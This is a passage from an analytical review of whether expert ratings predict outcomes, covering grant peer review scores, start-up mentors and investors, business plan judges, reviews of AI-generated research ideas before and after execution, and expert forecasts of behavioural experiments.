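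The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions, and nobody can check them without results from rejected projects. If each percentile point from 0 to 100 predicted the same difference in results, the same 0.10 would imply a correlation of 0.45 across all applicants. If scores predicted results only within the top fifth, that correlation would be less than 0.10.

In Li and Agha's data, the relation between scores and output flattens quickly. Grants near the top percentile produced 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants at the 10th percentile, while the difference between the 20th and 30th percentiles was 0.0004. Some of the flattening is an effect of the percentile scale, because on a bell curve the 20th and 30th percentiles are closer together than the 1st and 10th. That would explain why the first difference is three or four times the second, but it is more than a hundred times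 as large.

Other evidence suggests that the formula corrects too little. The psychologist Robert Thorndike developed a test for selecting trainee pilots, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with whether candidates completed training. Among the best-scoring 13%, the correlation was 0.18, whereas the formula would have predicted about 0.34. Applying the formula to the 0.18 would have given an estimate of 0.39 for all candidates, well short of the actual 0.64. The rough figure of 0.2 from Gallo and colleagues also comes from funded grants alone, so it would imply a higher correlation across all applicants. About 0.2 is a reasonable working estimate for grant review, but the true value could be half or twice that.

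### Is it a fair test?

In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015), Lindner and Nakamura argue that studies of this kind cannot validate or discredit peer review. Both worked at the NIH centre that manages most of the agency's reviews. They examined 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008, of which NIH funded 17.4%. Range restriction was severe, with 97% of the funded applications at the 30th percentile or better. The paper also uses the pilot example.

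Their other objections are harder to correct for. About 15% of awards went to applications that would have lost if NIH had followed the scores strictly. Staff at its institutes pick out weaker-scoring applications they think reviewers undervalued. The project that produces the papers may also differ from the one reviewers scored. Staff negotiate changes with applicants, who may fix a flawed design or drop an unnecessary experiment, but the original score stays on file. Budgets and durations also shrank between application and award, and shrank more for projects with worse scores.

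These changes affect the correlation in both directions. Careful selection and repairs help weaker-scoring projects catch up, which makes reviewers look less accurate than they are. Li and Agha saw an extreme case of this among the 1% of grants with percentiles above 50, where worse scores went with more citations. Budget cuts hold weaker-scoring projects back, which makes reviewers look more accurate. Neither explanation works well for the top-scoring applications, because NIH funded about 95% of them and changed them least. Yet Fang and colleagues found that one in six grants with a perfect percentile produced no citations.

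*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations* (2018) answers the same objections. Awards made for reasons other than score, such as national priorities, widen the range of funded scores, which makes a real relation between scores and results easier to detect. If a panel thought a project was still worth doing on a smaller budget, the project's results are still a fair test of the panel's judgement.

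Lindner and Nakamura's last objection is that citations are a poor measure of scientific value. They say scientists often cite a paper because it supports their argument, and that striking positive results attract more citations than sound negative ones. Some papers with over 1,000 citations have failed to replicate. If citations were merely a noisy measure of value, grant scores would correlate more strongly with value than with citations. For example, if citations had a correlation of 0.5 with value, a measured correlation of 0.21 between scores and citations would imply one of 0.42 between scores and value.

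But reviewers and citing scientists may share biases, such as favouring famous names or confident writing, which would make the measured correlation too high. Peng (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, found that proposals with more promotional wording were up to twice as likely to win funding, and that this wording also predicted how often the resulting papers were cited. Peng argues that such language reflects how innovative the idea is, but it may instead persuade both reviewers and readers whether or not the idea is innovative.

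Scores predicted patents about as well as they predicted citations in Li and Agha's study. This is a partial check on whether the citation result reflects academic prestige, since most of the patents they counted belong to private firms, which have less reason to care about it.

Lindner and Nakamura are right that nobody has measured the validity of grant review properly. They give several reasons why a strong relation between scores and results might look weak, but no evidence that the relation is strong. They write that a proper test would need funded projects chosen at random from the whole range of applications, carried out without improvements, and judged by something better than citation counts. Such a test would be very hard for a health agency to run, but much easier with small machine-learning experiments. Kanke's study, in which an AI system attempted all 415 proposals, comes close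 to it.

### Do reviewers judge the plan or the applicant?

Even a correlation of 0.2 between scores and results might have little to do with the plan. Reviewers see the applicant's name and record, and a strong scientist tends to do good work however good or bad the proposal is. Li and Agha controlled for the parts of a record they could count, but they couldn't control for what reviewers know about an applicant from conferences and gossip.

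Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2024), in *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions*, tested the title's question during a real competition, in which the Dutch Research Council was choosing among 182 early-career researchers for awards of €800,000. The Council recruited 41 extra "shadow" panellists, whose scores would not count. About half of them read each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the others read the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Simsek and colleagues then checked how often a shadow panellist ranked two applications in the same order as a regular panellist, who had read the CVs and full proposals.

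They agreed 58.9% of the time when the shadow panellist had read the full proposals and 55.2% of the time otherwise. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Simsek and colleagues conclude that withholding the full proposals has little effect on assessments.

The experiment was too small to support much confidence in that conclusion, and its data are compatible with both no effect and a useful one. Panellists would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the best estimate is that the full text raised agreement from 55% to 59%. That corresponds to a rise in the correlation between panellists from about 0.16 to 0.28, which would be substantial if real. The other measure, the gap between two panellists' scores, moved slightly in the opposite direction.

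Panellists who had all read the same proposals gave separate marks for the researcher and for the proposed research. They agreed on which of two researchers was better 59.7% of the time, but on which of two proposals was better only 53.4% of the time. Forscher and colleagues had found the same pattern at NIH, where reviewers agreed most about the investigator. If two readers can barely agree on which plan is better, their marks for the plan can't contribute much to a consistent ranking.

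A change at Hungary's research fund hints that an applicant's record can easily dominate reviewers' judgements. From 2020, the fund showed reviewers a score for each applicant's publications. *Supporting grant reviewers through the scientometric ranking of applicants* (2023) reports that the average score of funded applicants rose from 76.3 before the change to 82.2 afterwards. The fund did not randomise the change, so the rise may have had other causes.

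NIH reviewers do seem to give weight to the plan. Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, analysed more than 123,700 applications that reviewers had scored separately on five criteria. The score for Approach (the research design and methods) was the main predictor of the overall score. This may only show how reviewers justify an impression they have already formed, since the same people give both scores. R01 grants also pay for specific projects, while the Dutch award is for promising individuals, so reviewers could reasonably weigh the plan differently.

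If the plans all come from the same AI model, reviewers have no CVs to compare. Grant reviewers had names and track records to help them, so their validity of 0.2 could overstate what they would achieve from the text alone.

### Rejected applicants and AI scorers

Researchers can sometimes track applicants after a funder rejects them. This works for fellowships, because rejected applicants usually carry on doing research, whereas most rejected projects never happen. Van den Besselaar and Sandström compared successful and rejected applicants for early-career grants, and concluded that the decisions "seem to have no predictive validity", as *Getting funded in a highly fluctuating environment* (2022) quotes them. The winners performed no better than the best-performing rejected applicants. This comparison is hard on the winners, because it sets all of them against only the strongest of those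 rejected. But the winners also had the grant money, and it gave them no visible lead.

Reviewers' scores had almost no relation to later publications among winners of Hungary's Momentum grants, which fund new research groups. The correlations in *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders* (2018) range from −0.12 to 0.09. But with only 117 groups, chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.09 in either direction, so the study would usually miss a real correlation of 0.10.

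Research on AI scoring has so far added little evidence about what funded projects achieve, because researchers have mostly compared models' scores with reviewers' scores. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Yusuf and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B, a small model that funders can run on their own computers, score each of their 2,267 British applications up to ten times with varied instructions. The model's average scores correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average and 0.17 with the funding panels' average. It saw only two sections of each application, and today's strongest models would probably do better.

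*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, by Thelwall and colleagues, tested the same model on 142 Swedish fellowship applications. The model reached 0.33 when it read only titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it read the full text. The sample is too small to show that the extra text made the result worse, but, as in the Dutch experiment, there is no sign that it helped.

Agreement with reviewers is weak evidence that a model can predict results. If Gemma used no information about a project's outcome that reviewers lacked, and reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.21 with results, Gemma's correlation with results would be about 0.05. It might use information that reviewers lack, and the correlation would then be higher. Sikimić and Radovanović did use actual results, from projects at the physics laboratory Fermilab. Their conventional machine-learning models were good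 at predicting several measures of project outcomes, according to Thelwall and colleagues, but the study did not compare these predictions with expert scores.

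## Can investors and judges pick successful ventures early?

Investors and judges can pick successful ventures early, but usually only a little better than chance. A Canadian programme's grades distinguished successful inventions from unsuccessful ones well for some years, while judges' scores in a large Nigerian competition did not predict success. Ventures have an advantage over grants as evidence because many go ahead after an evaluator turns them down, so researchers can compare how the evaluators' favourites and the rest turned out.

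### Mentors who never met the founders

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a mentoring service for students, staff and alumni who want to start a company. A staff member writes a short summary of each idea and sends it to all the mentors, who are experienced entrepreneurs and executives. Each mentor then says whether they would like to work on it. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020) treats these replies as evaluations, and covers 251 mentors and 537 ventures. The mentors could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile, or enterprise software.

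*Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (2015), an earlier version of the study with 652 ventures, reports the size of the effect. Ventures counted as successful if they earned recurring revenue from the product, and 22.4% did. About 144 mentors saw each summary, and on average 4.5% of them volunteered. Ventures for which that share was one standard deviation (2.7 percentage points) higher were 3.75 percentage points more likely to succeed, after controlling for industry, intellectual property and other characteristics. Without those controls, the difference was 5.4 points, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.13.

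That result shows how well a crowd of mentors predicts success. An offer from any one mentor was associated with an increase of only about 2 percentage points in a venture's chance of success.

The mentors seem to have been better at identifying good ideas than bad ones. Chances of success were similar across the bottom three-fifths of ventures by mentor interest and rose only in the top two-fifths. This may be partly because the measure is crude, since a mentor who doesn't volunteer gives a hopeless idea and a decent one the same rating.

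The study's main strength is that a favourable evaluation itself did little to help a venture. Founders never learned how many mentors had volunteered, and the service started each venture with two to four mentors. The relation between evaluations and success also held when Scott and colleagues counted only the mentors who never met the founders.

### Is technology easier to judge than demand?

Scott and colleagues suggest that the industries differ because some ventures can change direction more easily than others. A web start-up can test an idea cheaply and drop it, so the business that eventually makes money may not be the one the mentors read about. A company whose product rests on a patent or years of laboratory work has less room to change. Consistent with this, mentor interest within the technical industries was most predictive for ventures that came out of academic research or had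 intellectual property. Scott and colleagues favour this explanation over another natural one, that experts can judge whether a technology is sound but not whether customers will want a product.

Two other details count against the idea that the mentors were judging technical merit. The summaries rarely included doubts about whether a technology would work, so mentors had little basis for judging this. And in the technical industries, interest from mentors with doctorates did not predict success, while interest from the others did, although the first group's average was noisier because each venture had about 30 mentors with doctorates and 109 without. Sample size is unlikely to explain why mentors' interest did not predict success in software and consumer products, because those industries supplied 384 of the ventures and the technical ones only 221.

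The records of the Canadian Innovation Centre, which evaluated inventions for a fee, provide better evidence for the technical explanation. An analyst spent five to seven hours on each idea, rated it on 37 characteristics and, after a group meeting, gave it a grade from A to E. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, found that four of the ratings were enough to predict which ideas would reach the market. These were functional performance, development risk, legal protection and profitability. The analysts' grades also reflected their estimates of potential sales and how long demand would last, but those estimates did not improve the prediction.

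This suggests, but does not prove, that the analysts judged products better than markets. The ratings overlap, so a statistical procedure can drop one because another contains the same information. Profitability also depends on demand.

### How well the Canadian grades held up

The Centre saw ideas of every quality, but most were poor. Researchers later telephoned the inventors to ask whether they had ever sold the product. The table shows the results for two periods.

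| Grade | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommended | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B: promising, needs more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C: go ahead, modest returns likely | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D: doubtful | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

In the first period, the grades predicted well which ideas would reach the market, with a pairwise accuracy of 81%, counting ties as half. If A to C is treated as a forecast of success and D or E as a forecast of failure, the correlation between forecast and outcome is 0.38.

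Åstebro and Koehler write that the analysts remained accurate in the second period, classifying 81% of ideas correctly, compared with 79% in the first. But the counts in the table imply that pairwise accuracy fell to about 60% and the correlation to about 0.15. The analysts had begun to give most ideas a D, including 26 of the 40 that later reached the market. The share of correct classifications doesn't reflect this decline because most ideas fail. Predicting that every idea would fail would have been right 89% of the time in the first period and 91% in the second.

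The grades may also have influenced the results, since an inventor who gets an E may give up. Åstebro and Koehler cite Åstebro and Chen, who found that this effect was small. The returns on inventions that reached the market also suggest that the grades reflected real quality. The median return was +26% for those with an A or B, −13% for those with a C and −29% for the few with a D.

### Business plan competitions

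A Nigerian business plan competition called YouWiN! provided a much larger test of judges. It drew almost 24,000 applications, and after a first screening and a training course, 4,517 entrants submitted plans averaging 13,000 words. Twenty trained judges scored anonymised copies on ten criteria. The entrants with the best 2,400 plans became semi-finalists, and 1,200 of them won about $50,000 each. McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, compared the scores with the outcomes of more than 2,000 entrants three years later. The scores did not predict business survival, employment, sales or profits among either winners or non-winners.

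Range restriction probably can't explain this. About half of the submitted plans reached the semi-final. If scores correlated at 0.2 with results across all the plans, the correlation among the semi-finalists should still be roughly 0.12, which would almost always be detectable in a sample of 1,000 firms. The firms also differed enough to tell apart. Among the winners still in business, a firm at the 90th percentile earned 100 times the profit of one at the 10th.

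Economists' simple models did a little better than the judges by using facts about the entrepreneur. Men in their thirties with high scores on ability tests tended to do best. McKenzie and Sansone also tried three machine-learning methods with 566 possible predictors, but on average these methods were no more accurate than the simple models. According to the World Bank's blog Development Impact, a single test of abstract reasoning often did as well. The best models picked out about 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, compared with 10% by chance.

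None of these models used the text of the business plans, because the researchers had no access to it. The comparison therefore shows that background data reveals little about a firm's prospects, but it doesn't test what a language model could learn from the plan itself.

Judges in Ghana were more successful. For *Identifying Gazelles* (2016), Fafchamps and Woodruff ran a competition for firms with two to 20 employees, in which 141 owners presented their plans to panels of three or four judges. Firms that the panels ranked higher grew faster over the next two years. A survey measure of the owner's ability, which combined reasoning, numeracy, schooling and financial literacy, explained more of the variation in growth than the rankings did. But adding the rankings to the survey answers still improved the prediction.

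The Ghanaian judges had an easier task in some respects. Most of the firms had been trading for years, and each owner spent half an hour presenting and answering questions. In Nigeria, 63% of the entrants were trying to start a new business, and the judges saw only documents. McKenzie and Sansone doubt that anonymity was the main reason the judges in Nigeria failed. Still, as with grants, the Ghanaian panels may have succeeded partly by judging the owner rather than the plan.

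### When the prize changes the result

The Nigerian competition also shows how much funding can distort these comparisons. The organisers chose 720 of the winners at random from the semi-finalists, so comparing them with the semi-finalists who lost shows the effect of the money. McKenzie, in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, found that winning raised the chance of having ten or more workers by over 20 percentage points. After three years, 94% of all winners were running a business, compared with 58% of the others.

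If a judge had picked half the entrants by tossing a coin and the competition had given them the money, these survival rates imply that the judge's picks would have had a correlation of about 0.4 with survival. That is higher than the Canadian analysts managed in their best years. In any study that compares funded ventures with unfunded ones, the effect of the funding can look like the evaluator's skill at picking. This is less of a problem for the Ghanaian study, because its prize was management training, which had no measurable benefit.

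### Professional investors

Venture capital firms have more information than competition judges and lose money if they choose badly. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses the records of a Chicago firm that considered 8,815 young companies between 2015 and 2021. The firm scored 366 of them in depth and invested in 114. The table covers the companies until March 2024, leaving out those the firm rejected because they were outside its region.

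| The firm's decision | Companies | Raised at least $1 million | At least $10 million | At least $25 million | Neither survived nor sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected without scoring | 5,041 | 24% | 7% | 3% | 56% |
| Scored, then rejected | 244 | 61% | 15% | 5% | 32% |
| Scored and funded | 114 | 88% | 32% | 13% | 26% |

The firm clearly had some skill, particularly in deciding which companies deserved a closer look. It invested nothing in the companies in the second row, so its money can't explain why they did better than those in the first. The gap between the second and third rows is harder to interpret, because the firm's funding may have helped the companies in the third. Jang and Kaplan think selection matters more, since the firm's average first investment was only about $110,000 and it rarely helped run the companies. Even so, two-thirds of the companies it chose never raised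 $10 million.

The firm scored each company's team, market, product and prospects for later funding or sale. A high team score predicted that a company would raise its first $1 million, but not that it would raise $10 million or survive. A high product score predicted raising $10 million or $25 million and a lower risk of failure. These companies were mostly in software, consumer goods, digital health and finance, where the MIT mentors had struggled. Investors who examine a product closely may therefore be able to judge ventures that look similar in a short summary.

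There is only thin evidence that the firm gave too much weight to the team, as Jang and Kaplan suggest, because the team score no longer clearly predicted which companies the firm funded once they held industry and timing constant. They also report that companies with high scores for both product and market did slightly better than the firm's choices. But they tried several combinations of scores on the same 361 companies, and the best of several tends to look good partly by luck.

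However, Jang and Kaplan report that Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) found that the scores a successful venture firm gave companies when it invested were unrelated to their eventual outcomes. That comparison includes only companies the firm had chosen to fund. Similarly, in the MIT study, mentor interest no longer predicted success among the ventures that had raised money from investors.

### A few winners pay for the rest

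Most venture investments lose money, and a few earn most of the profit. Scott and colleagues report that Kerr and colleagues found that 55% of the American start-ups that received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 closed at a loss, while the most profitable 6% produced half of the total gross return. Someone who predicted that no start-up would be in that 6% would be right 94% of the time but would miss all the companies that produced that half.

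Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well investors pick companies because it counts every mistake equally. Backing a company that fails costs an investor at most the amount invested, while turning down one that becomes hugely successful can mean missing a gain a hundred times as large. An investor can therefore be wrong about most companies and still do very well. Investors also limit their losses by investing in stages.

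Skewed returns also make evaluators hard to test. Jang and Kaplan give returns for 89 of the Chicago firm's investments. One company returned almost 70 times the firm's investment when a buyer acquired it. If the firm had invested the same amount in each company, that deal would have supplied about a quarter of all the money it got back. How the firm scored that one company could therefore heavily affect whether its scores appear to predict returns.

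This company was the firm's best investment, but it had raised less than $1 million, so it counts as a disappointment by Jang and Kaplan's main measure of success, the amount of venture capital raised. The measure is reasonable on average, since the median investment in companies that raised at least $10 million was worth three times its cost, while the median of the rest only broke even.

### Predicting success or predicting investors

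Raising money also depends on other investors' opinions. If investors share a liking for founders from famous companies, a model that learns this preference will predict well who gets funded, even if those founders don't build better businesses. The team score at the Chicago firm may be an example, since it predicted early funding and little else. In the technical industries, Scott and colleagues found that mentor interest predicted which ventures would both raise money and sell a product, but not which would raise money without ever selling one. So the mentors were probably not just anticipating investors' tastes.

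Machine-learning studies of start-ups also risk leaking information about the outcome into their data. Jang and Kaplan discuss two such studies from 2022, one by Davenport and one by Lyonnet and Stern, which conclude that investors in the United States and France put too much weight on the founders. Davenport's data came from PitchBook, a commercial database that describes companies as they are now. An investor deciding years earlier could not have seen that description, and a model that uses it may be treating the effects of success as causes.

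A language model's training text may also include the outcomes it is asked to predict. Recent models will identify a plan to rent out air mattresses on living-room floors as Airbnb's, even with the name removed. A high score on well-known companies may therefore come mostly from memory. A convincing test would use companies whose results became known after the model's training ended, and would measure success by revenue, survival or investors' returns instead of the next funding round.

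### When judges disagree

Investors disagreed about Airbnb at the start. The venture capitalist Fred Wilson turned it down, while some of his junior colleagues and Paul Graham, who founded the start-up programme Y Combinator, were enthusiastic. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2024) examines whether such disagreement is typical of successful start-ups, using data from 67 competitions in which 1,054 judges scored 2,650 start-ups from 1 to 7.

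The judges disagreed about as much as grant reviewers do. Gius reports a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.13, but under this measure scores of 4 and 5 count as just as much disagreement as scores of 1 and 7. Differences between judges of the same start-up accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.3 for a single judge.

Among start-ups with the same average score, those that divided the judges more did better. Start-ups whose scores were spread 20% more widely than average later raised about a third more money and were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have at least $1 million in yearly revenue. Gius argues that an idea everyone likes is easy for competitors to copy, so the most valuable ideas are ones that some sensible people reject. In line with this, disagreement predicted revenue only for start-ups whose descriptions were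 unlike the others'. Gius suggests that disagreement about more conventional start-ups was mostly noise.

The funding result has a simpler explanation, which Gius raises. Many venture firms will invest if a single partner is enthusiastic, which favours divisive start-ups whether or not they are good. The revenue result avoids this problem, but another of Gius's measures, the chance of a sale or stock-market listing, is largely a forecast by PitchBook, not a record of actual sales or listings.

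Disagreement might also simply be a sign of risky ventures, which would both succeed and fail more often. Gius rejects this explanation because divisive start-ups were no more likely to close. But the database Gius used to track closures includes only 1,060 of the 2,650 start-ups, and it probably leaves out early failures most often.

Averaging scores removes some of each judge's error, but it also removes any information in the judges' disagreement. Five scores of 4 have the same average as 7, 6, 4, 2 and 1. Panels lose the same information when they discuss a plan until their scores converge. Rewarding an AI agent's plan with the average of several judge models' scores would lose it too. A funder could keep this information by recording the spread of scores next to the average.

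But the spread is too unreliable to use alone for most decisions. With five judges, the typical number in Gius's data, chance alone makes the measured spread vary by about a third, which is more than the 20% difference Gius found. The spread is probably most useful for choosing between unusual ideas with similar averages, and only for an investor who can afford many failures to get one large success.

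## Do ideas that experts rate highly work when tried?

Expert ratings of untested ideas seem to be a weak guide to which ones will work. In the most direct test, researchers' scores for ideas barely correlated with the scores of the finished projects, although the test was too small to rule out a modest correlation. Experts have been much better at forecasting the results of some behavioural experiments, and the average of many forecasts has been especially accurate.

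### AI ideas looked better on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each wrote one proposal for a new way of prompting language models, on a topic such as factual accuracy, coding or bias. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide clues about who had written it, and 79 researchers scored the proposals blind. They rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible.

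*ResearchCube* (2026) reports that pairwise agreement between the reviewers was 56.1%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

The AI ideas had also gone through a much tougher selection. The agent produced 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which about 200 were not near-duplicates, and a judge model ranked those. Si and colleagues chose this model because, of those they tried, it was the most accurate at telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones (71%). For a second set of AI ideas, Si did the ranking by hand. So the reviewers saw the AI ideas most likely to appeal to them, while each human writer had submitted a single idea.

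### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 other researchers carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or the AI had written it. They completed 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

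The table gives the average scores, from 1 to 10, before and after execution, and the correlation between the two scores across the ideas in each group.

| Score | AI ideas, before → after | Correlation | Human ideas, before → after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.02 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −0.32 | 4.40 → 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.17 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.02 |
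| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −0.09 | 4.60 → 3.97 | 0.16 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. Effectiveness scores, which were predictions before execution and judgements of actual results afterwards, fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and 0.05 for the human ideas. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

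The evidence that the AI ideas ended up worse than the human ones is weaker. If we count each of the 181 reviews separately, the human projects scored significantly higher on effectiveness, excitement and overall quality. But the four or five reviewers of each project all saw the same results, so their scores were not independent. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, none of the final differences was significant.

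Poor execution probably doesn't explain why ratings fell further for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The people who carried out the AI ideas spent fewer hours on average (94 versus 113), but they had at least as much research experience, and reviewers gave both groups nearly identical marks for code quality and for following the original plan.

Part of the fall may be explained by the agent picking the top few of 200 ideas, which also favours ideas that the judge model had overrated. The human ideas were not selected this way. Si and colleagues did not test this explanation. Testing it would require carrying out some of the AI ideas that the judge model ranked low.

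### Did the better-rated ideas become better projects?

For the human ideas, the correlation for effectiveness was only 0.02. Their average score stayed almost the same because ideas that did better than expected offset those that did worse, so the stable average doesn't show that reviewers had judged them well. The eight correlations in the table range from −0.32 to 0.21 and average almost exactly zero.

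With 24 ideas in one group and 19 in the other, chance alone typically moves a correlation by more than 0.2 in either direction, so even the −0.32 is not good evidence that exciting AI ideas turn out badly. Combining the two groups' correlations for the overall score gives about 0.02, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.3. That interval includes both zero and the working estimate of 0.2 for grant review.

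The second set of reviews was noisy too. Suppose reviewers in both studies agreed about as well as Yusuf's grant reviewers, whose scores had a correlation of 0.24. The first study collected about two reviews per idea and the second about four. With so few reviews, the average scores from the two studies would have a correlation of just under 0.5 even if the ideas' true quality had not changed. A true correlation of 0.4 between quality in the first study and quality in the second would then appear as about 0.2, which is usually too small to detect with 43 projects.

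The study is therefore much better evidence that reviewers overrated the AI's ideas as a group than that their scores are useless for comparing ideas within a group. The overrating is still a problem for anyone choosing between sources of ideas. A funder who trusted the original scores would have preferred the AI's proposals, which scored more than a point higher on effectiveness, but the finished projects did not support that preference.

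### What reviewers missed

Many of the first reviewers assumed the ideas would work when scoring them. One called an AI idea hard to predict and wrote that it would be a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Such a score reflects how valuable a success would be but not how likely it is. Almost all the second reviewers took the results into account, and one marked an AI project down because its elaborate method barely beat a simple prompt asking for empathy.

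The second reviewers also found faults that had little to do with whether the method worked, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods, unusual metrics, heavy computing requirements and unexplained results. The first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked several of these, though some were visible in the proposals. Reading an experiment plan closely is tedious, and a weak comparison is probably harder to overlook in a finished paper.

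Researchers found some problems only when they tried to follow the plans. The plan for an AI-generated idea called "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting" included a test on ethical dilemmas from a "Moral Scenarios dataset". Si and colleagues report that the researcher assigned to it dropped that experiment because the dataset does not exist. Another AI-generated plan named two real datasets, but they lacked the information about speakers' social backgrounds that its experiments needed. A reviewer could have caught either problem in a few minutes by looking up the datasets, but nobody had to check them until the work began.

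That second plan, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", also called for native speakers of several languages to rate the outputs. One of the first reviewers thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the plan replaced the native speakers with a judge model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the project for having no human evaluation. Researchers made the same change to six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ones. Si and colleagues repeated their analysis without those six, and the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

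Ambitious promises are easy to write, so they can raise a plan's score even when nobody could keep them on the available budget. Human applicants make such promises too, but these human writers were better at proposing work that fitted into three months.

### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, and all the ideas concerned prompting, so the gap between AI and human ideas may not hold for current models or other kinds of research. No study with newer models seems to have repeated the whole design, in which experts score ideas before and after other people carry them out. Much of the research on generating ideas still doesn't include carrying them out. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), for example, tests a way of improving proposals but does not claim that the improved proposals would lead to better finished research.

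Other recent work tests ideas but doesn't compare the results with expert ratings. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), three models from 2025 (Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5) each proposed 50 ideas, then wrote and ran the code for them. A large fraction of the ideas ran successfully, and the best of the 50 beat the original solution. This is little evidence about a typical idea, since the best of 50 can be good even if most are useless. It does suggest that when experiments take few resources, one can run all 50 and keep the best instead of judging them in advance. Kanke's 415 small experiments also used recent models, but the ratings came from judge models, not experts.

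*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) examined whether a judge can recognise a tested idea. It paired 26 research ideas, all carried out by their authors, with untested rewrites. A judge who read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and being able to search the literature did not prevent this. Choosing at random would favour the rewrite in about 13 pairs, so the judge was not clearly better than chance. But nobody tested the rewrites, and some might have worked better than the originals.

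### Forecasting how hard people will work

Behavioural experiments offer a cleaner test than research papers because their results are measured rather than judged by another reviewer. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how different incentives would affect effort on a dull task. Nearly 10,000 online workers had pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Each worked under one of 18 conditions, such as a payment per 100 points, a donation to charity or a comparison with other people's scores. The experts saw the average score for three conditions and forecast the other 15.

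The average of all the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results. Ranking the conditions by that average gave a correlation of 0.83 with the true order, compared with only about 0.4 for an individual forecaster's ranking. On a bell-curve model, these rank correlations imply that the average would correctly pick which of two conditions did better about 82% of the time, and an individual forecaster about 64%. The typical error was 169 points for one forecaster, 114 for the average of five and 93 for the average of all the experts, so five experts were enough to get most of the improvement.

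The figures also imply that any two experts' forecasts correlated at only about 0.25, close to the level of agreement among grant reviewers. Experts who agree this little can still judge well as a group. These experts mostly made different mistakes, which averaging removed. In grant review, however, even the average score predicts results poorly.

Experts who were more senior, were cited more or had published on the incentive in question were no more accurate than other experts. Undergraduates, business students and online workers ranked the conditions as well as the experts did, but their guesses at the actual scores were further off.

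In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) drew straight lines between the three results the experts had seen and used them to predict the other conditions from the payment alone. This rule ignores psychology, yet its squared error was about the same as a typical expert's, so much of the experts' success may come from knowing that people work harder for more money. But the experts' average forecast also put the six conditions in which workers were not paid for their points in exactly the right order. The simplest version of Bowen's rule would predict the same score for all six, so the experts as a group knew something beyond the effect of payment.

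### Which programme gets people to the gym?

Experts had much less success with a large field experiment. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of 54 four-week programmes, designed by 30 scientists to encourage exercise, on 61,293 members of an American fitness chain. *Megastudy scepticism* (Collins) reports that 24 of the 53 programmes that researchers compared with a control group clearly worked, adding between 0.14 and 0.40 weekly gym visits to an average of 1.48. The best one offered a small reward for coming back after a missed workout.

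Behavioural practitioners, public health academics and members of the public all tried to predict the programmes' effects. Milkman and colleagues concluded that the forecasts failed to identify the most effective programmes. Timmerman Report's *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don't Fall Into the Cynicism Trap* (2022) quotes their finding of "no robust correlations" between predicted and observed effects.

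The forecasts were also far too high. Bowen compared the practitioners' forecasts with the results and did the same for two other sets of experiments.

| Experiments | Forecasters | Average effect they predicted | Average effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 gym programmes | 90 practitioners | 2.5 extra visits a week | About 0.17 extra visits a week |
| 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 more people per 100 | 2.1 more people per 100 |
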